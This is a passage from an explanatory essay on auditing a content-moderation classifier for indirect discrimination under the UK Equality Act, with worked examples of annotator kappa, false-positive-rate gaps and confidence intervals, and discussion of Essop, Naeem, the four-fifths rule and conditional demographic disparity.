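Here p_o is the share of posts on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each applied the label at random, as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

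Suppose two annotators label 200 posts.

| | Race | Gender reassignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Both apply the label** | 30 | 2 |
| **Only the first applies it** | 8 | 4 |
| **Only the second applies it** | 12 | 4 |
| **Neither applies it** | 150 | 190 |
| **Observed agreement (p_o)** | 90% | 96% |
| **Agreement expected by chance (p_e)** | 68% | 94% |
| **Kappa** | 0.69 | 0.31 |

For race, the first annotator applies the label to 38 posts (19%) and the second to 42 (21%). By chance, both would apply it to 0.19 × 0.21 = 4% of posts, and neither would apply it to 0.81 × 0.79 = 64%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and with observed agreement of 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

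The annotators' agreement is higher for gender reassignment, at 96%, but their kappa is much lower. At least one annotator applied the label to ten posts, and both applied it to only two of them. An auditor who saw only the agreement rate would overestimate how reliable the label is. The sample also has too few relevant posts to show how unreliable it is, so the next sample should include more posts that mention trans people.

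Because posts can have several labels, the auditor should calculate kappa for each label separately, using Fleiss' kappa if there are more than two annotators. The law sets no minimum kappa, and cut-offs such as 0.6 or 0.8 are only conventions. The most useful step is to read the posts on which annotators disagreed, identify the rule that caused the disagreement, rewrite it and test the new version on fresh posts. If disagreement persists, the auditor can calculate the error rates separately with each annotator's labels. A gap that appears with only one set of labels depends on how people read the definition.

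Annotators can agree on a label that is legally wrong. If both annotators put every post about non-binary people under gender reassignment, kappa would be 1 and the label would still be wider than the Act's definition.

### One classifier, two gaps

In this invented example, the auditor has 2,000 harmless posts. The reference group is the half that name men or women and don't mention anyone being trans. Of the other half, 700 name trans men or trans women and 300 name non-binary people. The table shows how many the classifier wrongly hid.

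| Harmless posts naming | Posts | Hidden | False positive rate | Gap from the reference group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The reference group** | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | | |
| **Trans men or trans women** | 700 | 56 | 8.0% | 2.0 points | −0.5 to 4.5 |
| **Non-binary people** | 300 | 60 | 20.0% | 14.0 points | 9.2 to 18.8 |
| **Trans and non-binary people together** | 1,000 | 116 | 11.6% | 5.6 points | 3.1 to 8.1 |

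The interval shows how much the gap might differ if the auditor had happened to draw other posts. About 95% of intervals calculated in this way contain the true gap. The standard error of a gap between two rates, p₁ from n₁ posts and p₂ from n₂ posts, is:

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap. The narrow label covers only trans men and trans women:

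- The standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94/1,000 + 0.08 × 0.92/700) = 0.0127, or 1.27 points.
- The interval is 2.0 ± 1.96 × 1.27, or about −0.5 to 4.5.

The pooled label adds non-binary people:

- The rate is (56 + 60)/1,000 = 11.6%.
- The standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94/1,000 + 0.116 × 0.884/1,000) = 0.0126, or 1.26 points.
- The interval is 5.6 ± 1.96 × 1.26, or about 3.1 to 8.1.

With the narrow label, the auditor would have to report no clear difference for trans people. This does not show that the classifier is fair, because the true gap could be anywhere from zero to 4.5 points. With the pooled label, the auditor would report that the classifier hides harmless posts about "trans and non-binary people" almost twice as often as those about the reference group, and that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

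Both statements are accurate, but a lawyer could mistake the pooled one for a finding about gender reassignment. The pooled gap is the average of the other two gaps, weighted by the number of posts (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 14 = 5.6 points). Three quarters of it (4.2 points) comes from posts about non-binary people, many of whom may not have the protected characteristic. It also depends on the mix of posts, and would have been 8 points with the same classifier if half the posts had named non-binary people.

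The auditor should therefore report all the rows of the table. The platform would learn that its most serious fault concerns non-binary people, and that there is too little evidence on trans people to draw a conclusion. It has good reason to fix the first problem whatever the legal position of non-binary people. If the rates stayed the same, about 1,100 posts naming trans people and 1,600 in the reference group would be enough for the narrow interval to exclude zero.

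An auditor who can send the classifier more posts doesn't have to decide how many in advance. Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 method trains two stand-in models that match the scores seen so far. One has the largest gap consistent with those scores, and the other has the smallest. The auditor sends the posts on which the two models disagree most, and stops when the largest and smallest gaps are close enough.

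The figures in the table are a simplification because they classify posts by the group named, and the person posting may not belong to that group. The 56 hidden posts about trans people may come from trans users, their parents, journalists or a charity. To learn whether trans users get a worse service, the platform would need labels for the users, perhaps from an optional survey.

### What a gap proves in court

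Suppose the platform ran that survey and found that it wrongly hides posts by a larger share of trans users than of other users. A trans user whose harmless post it hid might then claim indirect discrimination. The user would have to show that the threshold put trans people, including that user, at a particular disadvantage, but would not have to explain why the classifier behaves as it does.

The Supreme Court settled that last point in *Essop v Home Office*, reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (2017). The Home Office required staff to pass a Core Skills Assessment before they could apply for certain promotions. In 2010, consultants found that the pass rate of Black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the White candidates' rate. If half the White candidates had passed, only about a fifth of the minority ethnic candidates would have. Candidates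 aged 35 or over also did much worse than younger ones. Each result had a one in a thousand likelihood of arising by chance, and nobody knew why the groups' results differed.

Mr Essop, an immigration officer, and 48 colleagues sued. The Home Office argued that they had to prove both why the test disadvantaged their group and that each of them had failed for that reason. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. Lady Hale pointed out that no version of the definition since 1975 had required claimants to explain the disadvantage. The rule has to cause the disadvantage, but the reason it does so may be hard to see. She wrote that there is no generally accepted explanation for why women have lower chess grades than men on average, but an employer who required a high chess grade would still put women at a disadvantage.

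The engineers who built a classifier may be unable to say why it scores a harmless post highly, but under *Essop* that does not defeat the user's claim. The user still has to show that the rule caused the harm, and a statistical correlation is not always enough. The Home Office could have defeated a claim by someone who failed the test because he arrived late. Similarly, the platform could defeat a claim by a user whose post would have been removed anyway because it linked to a scam. The court sent the *Essop* claims back to the employment tribunal without deciding whether the assessment was discriminatory.

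The consultants in *Essop* combined all the non-White candidates into one group to make the analysis more reliable, although they had a finer breakdown. The tribunal left open whether this was appropriate, and the Supreme Court did not have to decide. The consultants' pooling was safer than the pooled label in the example above because everyone in the combined group had a racial characteristic that the Act protects, and section 9 allows a racial group to contain smaller ones. Section 7 has no equivalent rule that would bring all non-binary people into gender reassignment.

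*Naeem v Secretary of State for Justice*, decided in the same judgment, shows why the choice of pool matters. The Prison Service paid chaplains according to their length of service, and it had employed salaried Muslim chaplains only since 2002. In 2011 they earned £31,847 on average, against £33,811 for Christian chaplains. The Employment Appeal Tribunal compared only chaplains who had started since 2002, and found no discrimination. The Supreme Court held that the pool should include everyone the pay scheme affected, which meant all the chaplains. On the platform, the pool would be every user whose posts the classifier scores, rather than an auditor's 2,000 chosen posts or only the users who write about gender.

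Mr Naeem still lost, because the employment tribunal had found the pay scheme justified and the Supreme Court found no legal error in that decision. Lady Hale saw no shame in having to justify a rule. She also held that a tribunal must consider alternatives that are obvious or that the claimant suggests. The platform would probably argue that it needs the classifier to protect its users from abuse, and that some errors are unavoidable. An auditor can test that argument by running the classifier at other thresholds. If a slightly higher threshold halved the gap and let through little more abuse, the platform would find it hard to justify its chosen threshold.

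Audit results may also help a user who has little other evidence. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) describes a Dutch student's complaint that face recognition software for online exams often failed to recognise her, apparently because of her dark skin. In an interim judgment, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered her experience together with published research on face recognition, and held that the university now had to prove it had not discriminated. The judgment does not bind British courts, but section 136 shifts the burden of proof in a similar way.

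### Why four-fifths is not the test

Many fairness tools report whether a system passes the "four-fifths rule". The rule comes from American federal guidelines on selecting employees, which *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reproduces. If the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 50% of its male applicants and 38% of its female applicants fails, because the ratio is 0.76. Even in America, the rule is only a guide to how enforcement agencies will treat hiring and similar decisions.

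British law has no numerical threshold like the US four-fifths rule, in statute or case law, according to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), a paper on automated recruitment in the UK. Of the three hiring systems it examined, the two American ones, HireVue and Pymetrics, used the four-fifths rule, and the British one, Applied, did not. Neither the EHRC's employment code nor its Services Code sets a ratio that proves discrimination.

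The rule would also be a poor fit for the invented platform, because the result depends on whether the auditor counts the posts that stay up or the posts that the classifier hides. The classifier leaves up 94% of harmless posts about the reference group and 80% of those about non-binary people, a ratio of 0.85, so it passes. But it hides 6% and 20% respectively, so harmless posts about non-binary people are more than three times as likely to be hidden. The rule was written for hiring, where most applicants are rejected.

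Until 1999, most employees in Britain could not claim unfair dismissal until they had worked for their employer for two years. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women in the workforce met this condition. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.89, which is above four-fifths. The European Court of Justice said the figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period. When the case returned to the House of Lords, a majority held that the condition did disadvantage women, but that the government had justified it.

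The DWP's assessment of its Universal Credit model uses thresholds of 0.80 and 1.25, which are four-fifths and its inverse. A ratio outside these thresholds is a reasonable trigger for a closer look, but a ratio between them does not mean that the department has complied with the Act.

### Can one metric replace the legal test?

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that no metric can replace the legal test. The paper reviews European Union discrimination law, from which much of the *Equality Act 2010* derives, and finds that judges decide almost every element case by case: who belongs to the disadvantaged group, who is a fair comparator, how large a gap has to be, which evidence counts and whether the aim justifies the harm. Judgments use phrases such as "far more women than men" and rarely give a percentage. In cases about part-time workers,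 the European Court of Justice found a sufficient disadvantage where at least 87% of them were women. One of its advisers thought 60% would probably be too low.

Wachter and colleagues call this approach contextual equality and regard it as a strength, because it lets courts respond to local circumstances and to a history of disadvantage. Developers who built a fixed threshold into software would be making a political choice that belongs to judges, and could pick whichever metric made their system look best. A company accused of disadvantaging women could use what Wachter and colleagues call "divide and conquer", splitting the women into smaller subgroups, such as Black, White and Asian women, until none was large enough to fail the test.

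They still want courts to have better statistics, and propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard measure. It compares a group's share of the people who lose out with its share of those who benefit, among people who are alike in some relevant way. Their example is admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which seemed to favour men in the 1970s. Across six departments, women made up 32% of admitted applicants and 46% of rejected ones. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. After adjusting for department, women made up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, and the apparent bias disappeared.

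The measure can be applied to the invented platform's posts, which are alike in the relevant respect because all are harmless. Posts naming trans or non-binary people make up 116 of the 176 hidden posts (66%) and 884 of the 1,824 that stayed up (48%). If posts naming non-binary people are left out, posts naming trans people make up 56 of 116 hidden posts (48%) and 644 of the 1,584 that stayed up (41%). As Wachter and colleagues intend, the measure shows the size of the disparity but does not show whether it is unlawful.

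Most replies accept the main argument but question the remedy. Weerts and colleagues agree that legal compliance cannot be reduced to one metric or threshold, but think that the choice of what to adjust for needs its own justification. Adjusting for department at Berkeley, for example, assumes that it is acceptable for women to end up in the more competitive departments. Grazioso and colleagues add that if the factor is itself a proxy for the protected characteristic, adjusting for it can hide discrimination. On the platform, adjusting for whether a post contains the word "trans" would remove most of the gap without showing whether the classifier should react to that word.

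Wachter and colleagues also found that European courts seldom rely on statistics, but they noted that British case law was an exception, and in *Essop* Lady Hale called statistical evidence of disadvantage "commonplace". A well-designed audit is therefore more likely to matter in a British court. Their argument is strongest on justification, because no error rate can show how much wrongful hiding of posts is acceptable for the sake of removing abuse.

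A practical objection is that a platform checking millions of posts a day cannot ask a judge about each gap, and needs a number at which its staff must act. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring systems, reasonably argues that metrics are still valuable for spotting risks, even though a court may find a system discriminatory when it scores as fair on a metric, or accept a disadvantage because the organisation can justify it. The platform could decide, for example, that any gap whose interval excludes zero will lead to a review by named staff within a month. This rule would commit it to investigating those gaps without treating smaller ones as lawful.
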